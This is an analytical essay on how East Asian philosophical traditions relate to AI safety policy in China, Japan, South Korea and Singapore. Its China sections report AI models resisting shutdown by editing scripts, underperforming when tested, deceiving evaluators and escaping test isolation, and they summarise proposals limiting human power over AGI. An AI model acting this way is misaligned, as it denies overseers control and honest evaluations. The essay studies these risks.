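# How East Asian philosophical traditions shape national framings of AI safety in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

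## The traditions, the safety questions and how one could shape the other

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that people can no longer correct or stop. China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all issued principles, frameworks or laws relevant to it. Many writers explain these documents through Confucian, Buddhist, Daoist and Shinto ideas, which they say lead the four countries to frame AI differently from the West. A framing here is how a speaker presents a problem: what the danger is, who is responsible for it and what would count as a solution.

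Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, made the popular version of the claim in Asia Times after a second open letter in two years called for a halt to artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). He traces the alarm of its mostly Western signatories to an old fear of unrestrained invention, running from *Frankenstein* to the Manhattan Project. Chinese thought, he writes, has long seen intelligence "as a continuum within nature rather than a rival to humanity", so Chinese policymakers ask how AI can serve stability and productivity, and leave aside whether anyone should build it. Krikke also offers a second explanation, that Chinese planners trust the institutions that steered industrialisation to manage AI too. A government could have that trust without any Confucian influence.

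Other commentators give the label yet another meaning. Alex Lo (2026), in *China’s Confucian AI vs America’s oligarchic version*, contrasts the responsibility that Chinese officials and bosses have shown towards citizens and workers with an American technology industry that had announced more than 123,000 job cuts by early June. This contrast concerns employers' duties and has little to do with whether intelligence belongs to nature.

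Bing Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more careful version. Song directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. She offers three reasons why Chinese philosophers have panicked less than Western ones about existential risk:

- Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism all decline to place human beings above the rest of nature.
- The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, presents constant change as the normal condition of things.
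- All three schools stress self-cultivation, so that the first thing to put right is the human maker.

Song's qualifications weaken the thesis considerably. She reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed about some uses of AI, because robots in elder care threaten the family bonds on which Confucian ethics rests. Human-centred thinking remains common in industrialising China. Since AI is not a natural development, respect for nature can be a reason to guide it and sometimes suppress it, so the same premise supports both calm and restraint. Song also notes that many Chinese philosophers do not expect machines to surpass human intelligence. That is a forecast about technology, which new systems can overturn within a year without any change in the philosophical tradition.

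### Confucian ideas

Ren, usually translated as humaneness or benevolence, is the central virtue in the tradition that began with Confucius (551–479 BCE). In *The Analects of Confucius*, a collection of sayings that his students compiled, he gives different answers to several people who ask what ren is. His answer to one is "love others" (12.22). He tells another that ren means overcoming selfishness and keeping to propriety (12.1), and he gives a third a version of the golden rule (12.2). Ren is a trait that people develop through practice, mostly by behaving correctly towards those around them. It does not determine how much a machine should be allowed to do, which may be one reason the word fits so easily into policy documents.

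The relational self is the view that roles and relationships constitute a person. When a duke asks about government, Confucius answers that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son (12.11). He even prefers a father and son who conceal each other's wrongs to a son who testifies against his father over a stolen sheep (13.18). In *Philosophizing in the Era of AI*, the Korean philosopher Heisook Kim (2025) extends this view to political freedom. She argues that in Confucian culture individual freedom is inseparable from the well-being of the family or clan, whereas Christian culture modelled freedom on God's free will and defended it as an absolute value. Kim expects AI systems to enter communities in roles like those of family members, and thinks people will want them to be faithful and kind and to master the Korean honorifics that express respect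 for elders. She also warns that surveillance by companies or states threatens individual freedom, so people who hold a relational view of the person can still care about that threat.

Harmony (Chinese *he*, Japanese *wa*, Korean *hwa*) is a good ordering of different parts that keep their differences. The classic statement is *Analects* 13.23, which Chenyang Li's *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (2008) translates as saying that the morally refined person "harmonizes but does not seek sameness", while the petty person does the reverse. Li traces the idea to images from cooking and music. Yan Zi, a minister who died around 500 BCE, compared harmony to a soup in which the cook balances vinegar, sauce, salt and plum, adding what is lacking and reducing what is excessive. Li reads harmony as drawing its energy from tension between unlike elements, and as contrary to monopoly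 and hegemony.

In the *Analects* (13.15), Confucius is asked for a saying that could ruin a country, and he cites a ruler's remark that he enjoys only not being contradicted. Confucius says this does no harm if the ruler is good, but could destroy the state if he is bad. Applied to AI, this would favour outside testers with the standing to contradict a developer or a ministry. It is less clear how far the tolerance of disagreement extends. David Wong's *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020) describes ways in which harmony and the freedom to think differently can support each other, while granting that conflict between them is always possible. Yan Zi's image of harmony as a soup also leaves open who acts as the cook and decides when the flavours are in balance, and a government can easily claim that role.

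### Buddhist, Daoist and Shinto ideas

Buddhists reach a view of persons as dependent on others by a different route. In the *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta* (in English at Access to Insight), the Buddha argues for no-self, the teaching that there is no fixed self. If the body, feeling, perception, mental formations or consciousness were the self, he argues, we could command it to be as we wished, and nobody can. Each is also impermanent, and what changes and brings pain is not fit to be regarded as "my self". The teaching of dependent arising extends this thought to everything, holding that things exist only through their conditions. In the Buddha's formula, when this is, that is, and when this isn't, that isn't.

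Compassion enters with Śāntideva, in verse 8.102 of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide to the Buddhist path by an eighth-century Indian monk. His argument has four steps:

1. No enduring self exists to own suffering.
2. Suffering therefore does not come divided into mine and yours.
3. Pain is something to dispel simply because it is pain.
4. So nobody has grounds for relieving only their own.

An obvious objection is that a person's future self continues the present one, while a stranger's does not, so it makes sense to protect only the first. Later Tibetan commentators reply that a "continuum" of mind is only a label for a series of moments, as "garland" is for a string of beads. Harris points out in *Altruism in the Charnel Ground* that Śāntideva's argument appears in a chapter otherwise made up of meditations for weakening attachment and strengthening compassion, so he may have meant it partly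 as an exercise. Either way, the argument gives a reason to care about harm to any being that can suffer, but no guidance on who should be able to switch a machine off.

Daoism and Shinto have looser links to AI. Song quotes Laozi, by tradition the founder of Daoism, as saying that humans take their law from the earth, the earth from heaven, and heaven from the *dao*, or way, whose law is "its being what it is". She suggests that AI could be one more kind of super-being in a tradition that already has many immortals. Shinto is the Japanese practice of honouring *kami*, spirits or powers that people associate with places, natural things and ancestors, and it has no founding text comparable to the *Analects*. Some writers argue that such ideas make Japanese people readier to accept robots, a thesis called techno-animism. But Shinto and Buddhism have mixed for more than a thousand years, which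 makes it hard to attribute a Japanese attitude to Shinto alone. Hiragana Times' *The Man Who Chose Harmony in an Age of Blood* notes that the same people still marry at shrines and hold funerals at temples.

### Harmony as a slogan

In September 2004 the Chinese Communist Party, under Hu Jintao, adopted the "socialist harmonious society" as a goal. According to *Harmonious Society*, an entry in China Media Project's dictionary of Party language, the leadership was responding to discontent over inequality and other costs of rapid growth, and the Party's decision listed "maintaining social stability" among the tasks. Internet users soon began to say that a post had "been harmonised" when censors deleted it, and the river crab, whose Chinese name sounds like "harmony", became a symbol of censorship. *Harmony as language policy in China* (Wang et al., 2012) describes the same change, from a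 classical ideal to a proper name for the state's maintenance and enforcement of order. Harmony in this second sense would suit the ruler in *Analects* 13.15, who enjoys ruling because no one contradicts him.

The timing suggests that political need came first. The Hoover Institution dates the return of traditional themes in Party rhetoric to the aftermath of the Tiananmen crackdown in June 1989. USCC, the US Congress's commission on economic and security relations with China, regards Confucianism as a natural choice for authorities worried about unrest, because it emphasises ethical behaviour and self-discipline. The Party's own 2004 text supports them on this point, which matters because both are American institutions and might read the Party ungenerously.

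Harmony has a parallel history in Japan. Japanese tradition credits Prince Shōtoku with a constitution, written in the early seventh century, that opens with the words "Harmony is to be valued". In 1937 Japan's Ministry of Education turned harmony into wartime doctrine in *Kokutai no hongi (Fundamentals of our National Polity)*, a pamphlet that eventually circulated in more than two million copies. It presented harmony as the fundamental way of Japan and individualism as the root of Western ideologies, and claimed that individualism could produce only clashes between people who assert their egos. Alongside harmony it taught unquestioning obedience to the emperor, and it divided the world's learning into an analytical West and an intuitive East. Present-day writers who explain attitudes to AI by Eastern harmony and Western individualism mostly have no such purpose, but the contrast they rely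 on was once official propaganda. Readers can therefore conclude very little from the word "harmony" in a government text until they know which use its drafters had in mind.

### The traditions in the four countries today

China, Japan and South Korea inherited different forms of Confucianism and broke with it in different ways. Martínez Zubillaga (2025), in *Confucianism in International Relations*, traces the Chinese case from the end of the imperial examinations in 1905, through the student-led attacks of 1919 and the persecution of the Cultural Revolution, to a gradual recovery after Deng Xiaoping came to power. The Communist Party now draws cultural legitimacy from a tradition it once tried to eradicate. In Japan, Confucians ranked loyalty and gratitude above ren (benevolence), partly because landless samurai depended on their lords. The state's wartime use of Confucianism made it a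 political taboo after 1945, though habits derived from it persist. In Korea, the old state orthodoxy survives as a diffuse moral language that Koreans still argue about.

Buddhism is spread just as unevenly. Most Japanese households encounter it through funerals and memorial rites. In South Korea, Christians outnumber Buddhists, and in China, the Communist Party, which is officially atheist, supervises the temples.

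Singapore is in South-East Asia and is officially multiracial. About three-quarters of its residents are ethnic Chinese, with large Malay and Indian minorities, and Buddhists were the largest religious group in the 2020 census, at just under a third of residents. It belongs in the comparison because its government has promoted strongly communitarian official Shared Values, while its law descends from English common law and its economy depends on foreign firms. Singapore's framing of AI safety should resemble China's if Confucian heritage is a major influence on AI policy, or that of other small, open economies if legal inheritance and trade matter more.

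### The vocabulary of AI safety

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the values that its makers or users intend. The difficulty of doing this was recognized before modern AI. Urbanomic's *Cultivating Intelligence* describes how Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, explained it through "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a poor family wishes for money and receives it as an insurance payment for their son's death. Wiener warned that a game-playing machine set to win will likewise do so without regard for anything outside the rules. Misalignment in this sense doesn't require a hostile machine, so the technical problem is the same whether a culture sees AI as a rival or a companion.

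Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, social collapse or human extinction. Either can exist without the other. If a trading program's owners cannot halt it for an hour, they have lost control of it, but this does not threaten civilisation. A group could also cause a catastrophe by using an AI it fully controls to design a pathogen. A government may therefore have strict rules on human oversight but no policy on catastrophic risk.

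"Autonomy" needs the most care because it has two meanings. Machine autonomy is an AI system's capacity to act without human approval of each step. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity and right to direct their own life. Song means personal autonomy when she reports that Chinese philosophers fear for human autonomy in an age of data manipulation. Limits on machine autonomy can protect personal autonomy, but they can equally protect the authority of a company or a state, so a rule that humans must stay in control is incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

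### How a tradition could influence policy

Suppose that a health ministry requires hospitals to ensure that someone can halt any AI system on a ward, and that the rule's preamble mentions ren. A tradition could contribute to such a rule in four ways, each requiring different evidence.

1. It may supply vocabulary only. The test is substitution: if "patient welfare" could replace "ren" without changing any duty in the rule, the tradition contributed the wording.
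2. It may justify a decision that officials made for other reasons. Dates and drafts show this best. If the ministry had settled on the halt requirement after an accident, and the reference to ren arrived in the final draft, then ren was the justification and the accident the cause.
3. It may shape public attitudes. Surveys and experiments can show this, provided that they measure people's beliefs or practices and do not simply compare nationalities. Showing an effect on policy takes a further step, namely evidence that officials responded to those attitudes.
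4. It may change the policy itself. Here one would want a provision that governments with similar interests but other traditions did not adopt, together with some record that the drafters' reasons came from the tradition. Both are hard to find.

Defenders of the cultural claim can fairly reply that officials absorb a tradition at home and at school, and can be guided by it without citing it. The absence of a tradition from a text is therefore weak evidence against its influence. But if an influence doesn't appear in wording, attitudes or differences between decisions, nobody can tell whether it exists.

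The test also has to allow for rival explanations, of which five recur:

- State interest. A ruling party that fears unrest will want AI to serve stability, whatever its philosophers think.
- Industrial structure. A country whose firms sell robots has reason to present robots as partners, and one whose firms mainly deploy foreign models will worry about different things from one that builds its own.
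- Ageing populations. Shortages of carers make machines in the home attractive.
- Alliances. Governments tend to adopt the language of the states on which their security depends.
- Imported legal models. Drafters borrow categories and whole clauses from foreign laws and international principles.

When a tradition and a rival explanation predict the same policy, the policy alone cannot show which of them produced it, so the most informative cases are those where they predict opposite things. In elder care, for example, an ageing society would be expected to welcome care robots, while the Confucian scholars whom Song describes would be expected to resist them because they see care as the children's duty. Kim's view is more favourable to the robots, which shows that the Confucian prediction is itself uncertain.

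Five questions put these distinctions to work on a national document:

1. Do the drafters name a tradition, or use a term that belongs to one?
2. What do they require of human control, and whose control is it?
3. How much machine autonomy do they permit?
4. Do they address catastrophic risk, and does any duty follow?
5. Would a rival explanation predict the same provisions?

If a document names a tradition but takes only the positions its government's interests would predict, it is evidence only that the tradition supplied vocabulary or justification. The strongest evidence that a tradition shaped a country's framing of AI safety would be a position on control, machine autonomy or catastrophe that those interests would not predict and that can be traced to the tradition.

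## China's 2019 principles and the language of harmony

In May and June 2019, two groups of experts in Beijing published AI principles a little over three weeks apart, and both used the word "harmony" in a heading. The computer scientist Zeng Yi helped draft both texts and has written at length about what living in harmony with machines would involve, so readers can compare his philosophy with what the official document requires.

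### Who wrote the principles, and what they require

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* came out on 25 May. Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the lead drafter, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, led the release. Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry alliance endorsed the text that day. The alliance's members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a news report on China Services Info. The text has fifteen principles, grouped under research and development, use, and governance.

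The national text followed on 17 June. China's Ministry of Science and Technology had set up an expert committee in March, and New America's *Translation* (2019) lists its seven members: five academics, including Zeng and the chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and one person each from the retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition firm Megvii. An introduction to the committee's Chinese original, *新一代人工智能治理原则*, describes online suggestions, repeated expert discussions and outside consultation. MERICS, a German think tank on China, considered the result the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. Both texts are soft law, with no penalties attached. The national principles are:

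1. Harmony and friendliness
2. Fairness and justice
3. Inclusivity and sharing
4. Respect for privacy
5. Secure/safe and controllable
6. Shared responsibility
7. Open collaboration
8. Agile governance

The harmony principle is one sentence long in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). Under it, AI development should conform to human values and moral standards, "promote human-machine harmony", help civilisation to advance, and aim to make humanity as a whole better off. It should be premised on safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights, and it should avoid misuse and prohibit abuse and malicious application. The committee does not define human-machine harmony, say who must bring it about, or give a way to tell whether a product has it.

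Individual words in the English versions are not always a reliable guide to the Chinese. Both English versions use "human rights" for *renlei quanyi*, "the rights and interests of humankind", a looser phrase than *renquan*, the usual term for human rights. The official English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also mentions the United Nations' sustainable development goals, while the Chinese mentions only sustainable development. The translators seem to have had a foreign audience in mind.

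China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later restated the principle without the word "harmony" and kept the same demands on developers. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 repeated the clauses on common well-being, societal security and rights and interests almost word for word, but put them under a "people-centred" approach and left human-machine harmony out of the sentence. The two expressions evidently served the same purpose. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, a survey of Chinese thinking on AI ethics, notes that the expert committee still used the harmony phrase in its *Ethical Norms* of 2021, alongside "people-centred".

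The texts differ most in what they apply the idea of harmony to and in how explicitly they mention future AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people across all cognitive abilities.

| | Beijing principles (May) | National principles (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Cooperation among disciplines, organisations and regions in governing AI, to avoid a "malicious AI race" | Harmony between humans and machines |
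| Control | Continuous efforts to improve robustness, reliability and controllability | Continuous improvement of controllability; auditing, supervision and tracing to come gradually |
| Long-term risk | Research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial | Research into risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |

Both groups treat control as a quality that engineers should keep improving. Neither specifies who may stop a system or rules out building one that nobody can stop. Detailed duties of that kind came only with China's later safety frameworks. The Beijing text goes further than the national one on catastrophic risk. Leading universities, and an alliance that included the country's largest technology firms, endorsed long-term planning for superintelligence in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that Chinese institutions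 did not worry about it. The national text does not mention "AGI" or "superintelligence", although Zeng sat on the national committee too. His colleagues may have removed the terms, or perhaps nobody proposed them.

### From harmony to symbiosis

Zeng's interest in harmony is older than either document. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles by counting which of ten topics each one covered. One set, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, was hosted on the website of Zeng's own research group and covered eight topics in little detail. Most of the 27 left out AGI and superintelligence. The paper ends by recommending more attention to safety, long-term planning for superintelligence, and a move from human-centred to "harmonious" design, which would treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". That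 it recommends harmony alongside planning for superintelligence counts against the view that the idea of harmony makes Chinese researchers relaxed about AI.

His argument from the traditions to symbiosis is scattered over slides, principles and papers. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Harmony holds between parties that remain different. Zeng, in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from 2020, traces the idea to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE and widens the circle: first self, family and governments, then races and countries, and finally humans and AI.
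2. To belong in that circle, an AI must be more than a tool. Zeng thinks present systems only process information. AGI and superintelligence would be living beings.
3. A living being more capable than humans had better be good. Zeng, in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a later talk, offers three models for such a being: the *junzi* or exemplary person of Confucianism, the *zhenren* or true person of Daoism, and the *juezhe*, the awakened one, of Buddhism.
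4. People cannot make an AI good only by correcting it from outside. It needs a self and empathy of its own.
5. Harmony makes demands on both sides, so human values will have to change as well.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Zeng takes from Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Confucian who held that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil. Wang summed up his teaching in four sentences: the mind in itself is without good and evil; both appear when intentions form; conscience tells them apart; and moral practice means doing good and removing evil. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, apply this to machine learning. An untrained model, they say, has neither good nor evil, and training on human data introduces both. Developers then use human feedback, rewarding answers that people prefer, to teach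 the model which is which. But knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking, on their reading of Descartes, requires a self. They argue that "I think, therefore I am" is a valid inference but "you think, therefore you are" is not, so an observer cannot confer thought on a machine.

They would therefore start with a sense of self and build on it. An AI would first learn to perceive its own body and the effects of its actions, then to tell itself from others and infer what they think, then to share their feelings, and from there to act altruistically and reason about morals. Zeng's laboratory has worked on the earlier stages for years, with robots that recognise themselves in mirrors, a robot version of the rubber-hand illusion, and a model of robot pain.

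It is unclear how much of this comes from the traditions. The account of how morality arises, from a mother's care for her young to concern for kin and group, comes from the neurophilosopher Patricia Churchland. The central place of the self fits the Asian sources badly. On the relational view, roles and relationships constitute a person, whereas Zeng's machine acquires a self first and learns about others afterwards. Buddhists deny that there is a fixed self, yet one of Zeng's three models is a buddha. He could fairly reply that he means only the ability to tell one's own body and actions from other people's, which Buddhists can accept. But in that case Buddhism gives his argument an ideal figure and none of its premises.

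Di Toro questions whether a being without feeling can have empathy, since in the Chinese tradition *xin*, the heart-mind, is at once bodily, emotional and rational. Zeng's work on robot bodies partly addresses this, but it offers little for language models, which have no bodies. Zeng and colleagues call the current method of aligning language models through human feedback "very misleading".

The fifth step leads to the least conventional conclusions, which appear in Zeng, Lu and Sun's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023). The paper sets out eleven principles for AGI and superintelligence, six for humans and five for both. AGI must not harm people or stand by while they come to harm, must comply with the law, and may protect its own existence only where this endangers nobody else's. These rules resemble Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, except that AGI has no duty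 to obey human orders. Humans must follow a version of the Confucian golden rule and not do to AI what they would not want AI to do to them. They must respect its privacy so long as this creates no actual danger. They must not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for humanity's own benefit, unless these pose "an extreme existential risk to human existence".

That last clause limits human control, which one would not expect from any ministry's interests, and Zeng openly connects it with harmony and the golden rule. This makes it a plausible example of a position on control that a tradition helped to shape. But it is a proposal by three researchers about beings they distinguish from the "machine intelligence" of the day, and the national principles contain nothing like it.

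### Why Zeng still wants red lines

Zeng supports strict limits on AI alongside the symbiosis principles. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call clear red lines crucial to preventing threats to human existence. On a slide in his talk on harmony with AGI, Zeng rules out "giving up of meaningful and sufficient human control". In the same talk he warns that an AI able to modify itself might learn to exploit human limitations, change its goals, or destroy people before they noticed. He wants red lines for humans too, since people in full control of a machine can also cause a catastrophe.

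The 2025 paper contains the fullest case for combining the two. Zeng and colleagues begin with the weakness of existing methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. In one method, a weaker model trains a stronger one. Researchers have recovered much of GPT-4's ability using a GPT-2-level supervisor, but a stronger model might deceive its supervisor or lose the incentive to keep learning from it. This makes an AI that cares about people of its own accord appealing, but Zeng and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on that either.

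- The ability to understand what others think, on which empathy depends, is also what a skilled manipulator needs.
- In a moral dilemma, an AI's own standard of justice may not match the priorities of the people affected.
- Nothing guarantees that AGI or superintelligence will live in harmony with humans, even if humans do their part.

In the paper, humans keep the final decision, external supervision sets "inviolable red lines", and the work has to begin early, while people can still control the systems. These reasons are the ones safety researchers give elsewhere, and none comes from Confucius, Laozi or the Buddha. The paper cites many of those researchers.

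Zeng and colleagues want future AI to be able to reconstruct its own safety boundaries as human values evolve, but it is hard to see how any red line could then remain inviolable. They also expect humans and superintelligence to shape their shared values together. If most people came to accept something they would reject today, after twenty years of conversation with an AI far more persuasive than they are, they would find it hard to tell whether they had been successfully co-aligned or manipulated. One fix would be to settle in advance which human decisions no AI may influence, but the paper does not attempt this. Its evidence that empathy can be built into machines consists of early experiments with simple agents.

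### The comparison with Europe

Even if harmony added little to the national principles, they might still differ from Western ones in meaning. Fung and Etienne (2021) argue this in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, which compares the Chinese committee's list with that of the European Union's expert group on AI. Both lists include fairness, privacy, safety and responsibility, but Fung and Etienne contend that the similarity is misleading because people who agree on a word may have different questions and goals in mind. They find that the Chinese committee mostly names goods to promote, while the European group mostly names harms to prevent, and they connect the Chinese approach with Confucian harmony.

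The contrast is only partly accurate. In DigiChina's translation of the eight principles, forms of "promote" occur eleven times and "prohibit" once. The official English version is sterner, stating that the illegal use of personal information and the use of AI for illegal activities should be "strictly prohibited". A simpler explanation for the emphasis on promotion is that the office that set up the committee was charged with advancing the 2017 national AI development plan, which aims to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. An office with that task would probably favour promotion in any culture. The European group worked in a legal order built around fundamental rights, which individuals can invoke against the state.

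The "Mr. Science" in their title is the name that Chinese reformers of the 1910s gave to the force they hoped would modernise the country. Many of them saw Confucianism as the obstacle. Faith in technology and reverence for Confucius are both Chinese traditions, but they conflicted for much of the twentieth century. A committee that wants more AI and speaks of harmony may have taken its policy from the reformers' faith in science and only its wording from Confucianism.

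Others disagree about whether harmony is the distinctive element. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, calls its use in AI ethics unique to China. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a study of Chinese academic writing, instead identifies inclusivity and openness, which three government-backed Chinese texts of 2019 add to the five internationally common principles they share. In a 2021 essay, *Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence is not a Zero-Sum Game*, Zeng attributes harmony to Japanese, South Korean and African thought as well as Chinese, and hopes that a shared concept will help countries to cooperate without becoming alike. His slides, however, describe the Japanese *wa* as unity and conformity within a group. This is close to the sameness that *Analects* 13.23, which he quotes in the same presentation, contrasts with harmony.

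### Classical ideal or Party slogan

Di Toro considers "human-machine harmony" consistent with *Analects* 13.23. Chinese readers in 2019 would also have remembered Hu Jintao's 2004 slogan "harmonious society", which became a byword for censorship. Fung and Etienne make this connection too.

The wording partly supports the political reading. The harmony principle makes societal security a premise of AI development, and the preamble includes the goal of a "community of common destiny for humanity", a phrase common in Xi Jinping's diplomacy that also appears in the Beijing text. But Hu had left office years before, and Di Toro observes that harmony, though still important, is less prominent in Xi's language than it was in Hu's. The committee also applied the word to machines, and the principle contains no duty concerning speech or unrest.

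The classical reading does not fit the text well either. The committee wants AI to *conform* to human values, which demands sameness on the point that matters most. That demand may be right, and it is roughly what engineers mean by alignment, but it does not come from *Analects* 13.23. Only the principle on open collaboration, with its "full respect for each country's principles and practices", comes close to harmony among parties that differ, and a government that dislikes foreign criticism would favour that clause with or without the classical idea.

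Zeng has both supported official policy and criticised how AI is used in China. In the interview *Yi Zeng*, Jia (2020) asked him whether people should give up privacy for protection against COVID-19. Zeng said that the Chinese self is a "relational self", so one person's freedom must not seriously endanger other people's health, and he praised the health codes that tracked infection. Here he was using a tradition to justify a policy that officials had adopted to stop an epidemic. But he immediately added that this value needs to go together with the protection of personal data, and his slides cite a survey of 1,137 people who still cared about privacy during the pandemic. He also criticised Chinese schools for using emotion recognition on pupils, partly because it damaged relations between students and teachers, and food-delivery algorithms that pushed riders into breaking traffic rules.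 An apologist for order would be unlikely to make these criticisms. However, *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, ran a shortened version of his 2021 essay, and the essay presents harmony as part of China's policy for global cooperation on AI.

Most likely, the phrase got into the national principles because people with different aims could all accept it. A philosopher of symbiosis could read it as a first step towards living with AGI, an official as a call for stability, and a company as a promise of friendly products. Zeng told Jia that the committee's most critical principle was fairness and justice, which is second on the list. There is only weak evidence that the idea of harmony influenced more than the wording of the national text.

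Seven years later, AI was a recurring subject at the 12th Nishan Forum on World Civilizations, held on 28 and 29 September 2026 in Qufu, the area of Confucius's traditional birthplace. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), a report by the state news agency, quotes Dimitra Amarantidou, who teaches at Shandong University's institute for Confucian studies, as saying that Confucius has no answer for people who want to know how to regulate rogue AI agents. She thought he could help people ask a better question, about what it means to be human, and her advice from the *Analects* was to "keep the humans at the center". Zeng had drawn nearly the opposite advice from the same tradition when he urged designers to move beyond human-centred principles. Xue Lan, who had chaired the 2019 committee, also spoke at the forum. In the remarks Xinhua reported, he complained of fragmented institutions, diverging approaches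 among the major countries and too little safety governance, and did not mention harmony.

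## China's safety frameworks and the language of human control

The 2019 expert committee asked for research into the risks of increasingly advanced AI without describing any of them. Five years later, another Chinese body described AI systems that copy themselves and compete with people for control. By the end of 2026, Xi Jinping had spoken publicly about losing control of AI, and the Communist Party's theory journal had printed a warning about human survival. This shift toward explicit warnings is unexpected if Chinese philosophy makes officials calm about AI, as Krikke supposes.

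### Three versions of the framework

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The first version's stated purpose was to carry out the foreign ministry's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. All three versions are soft law.

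| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people could lose control | A future AI obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first, then resources, copying and power-seeking | AI is starting to improve itself recursively and may outrun human foresight |
| Principle on control | None of its own | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same heading, over text on AI agents and human control |

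In version 1.0, the committee treated the danger as one nobody could rule out. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises a scenario in which a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and so compete with humans for control. Self-awareness is the odd item on this list because the machine in Wiener's warning was dangerous without it.

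Version 2.0 adds a cause to the start of the sequence, an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. This makes a regulator's job harder, because repeated tests give some warning when abilities grow gradually, but after a sudden leap earlier results reveal little about the current system. Version 2.0 also adds the principle of preventing loss of control. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

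TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, Shandong province (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). In the preface, the committee writes, without offering any measurement, that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" of autonomous learning and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build a better AI, which is then better at building the next, so each round may go faster than the last. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and master. The preface is less alarming than the 2024 scenario in version 1.0 in one respect, because it doesn't describe a machine that seeks power, but it presents a trend that has already begun, whereas 1.0 described a possibility.

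A second change is easier to miss. Among the ordinary defects of models, a few lines below the tendency to make things up, TC260 lists "behaviour deviating from expectations". To finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed text beside the entry gives cases from industry reports:

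- Models told to shut down kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Models that noticed they were in a test lowered their performance or disguised what they had done.
- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and entered real external systems.

The committee names no company, but the third case matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Version 1.0 placed unauthorised resource-gathering in a distant scenario, whereas version 3.0 treats it as a fault that companies should test for in products they already sell. The committee says such behaviour calls into question whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests are meaningful. Safety researchers outside China ask the same questions about the same incidents.

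Version 3.0 also gives more space to grading risks, though SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European standards project in China, says the 2025 version introduced the principles for it. Under 3.0, an assessor grades a risk by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, then chooses measures to match. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state-media report, experts describe three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledges in the same report that routine professional testing of safety guardrails still needs to be built up, so the grading system is ahead of the testing needed to support it.

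The document includes a separate risk-management framework for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, which fills nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese half. In the main text, TC260 warns about agents that exceed their permissions, misread what a user wants, use tools that an attacker has tampered with, or act on a corrupted memory. Much of this extends guidelines on agents that the CAC issued with other bodies in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and state that users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

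This is an unusually concrete but incomplete answer to the question of which humans are in control. Suppose a user tells an agent to go ahead with a purchase that the developer's monitor has flagged as fraudulent. The developer must be able to block the purchase, but the user must also have the final say. These requirements are compatible when the agent is misbehaving but much harder to reconcile when the user is.

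In the framework's opening principles, the committee pledges to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risk. The same paragraph makes innovation the first priority. The principles call for timely measures against risks to human survival, but they do not specify a capability or test result that would require a developer to stop.

### Which words the drafters use

In the 2019 principles, human-machine harmony came first. A count of the Chinese text of 3.0, from its contents page to its entries on cyberattacks, gives the following:

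| Term | Times | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony (*hexie*) | 0 | – |
| People-centred (*yi ren wei ben*) | 1 | The preface |
| Values (*jiazhiguan*) | 1 | An entry on unsuitable training data |
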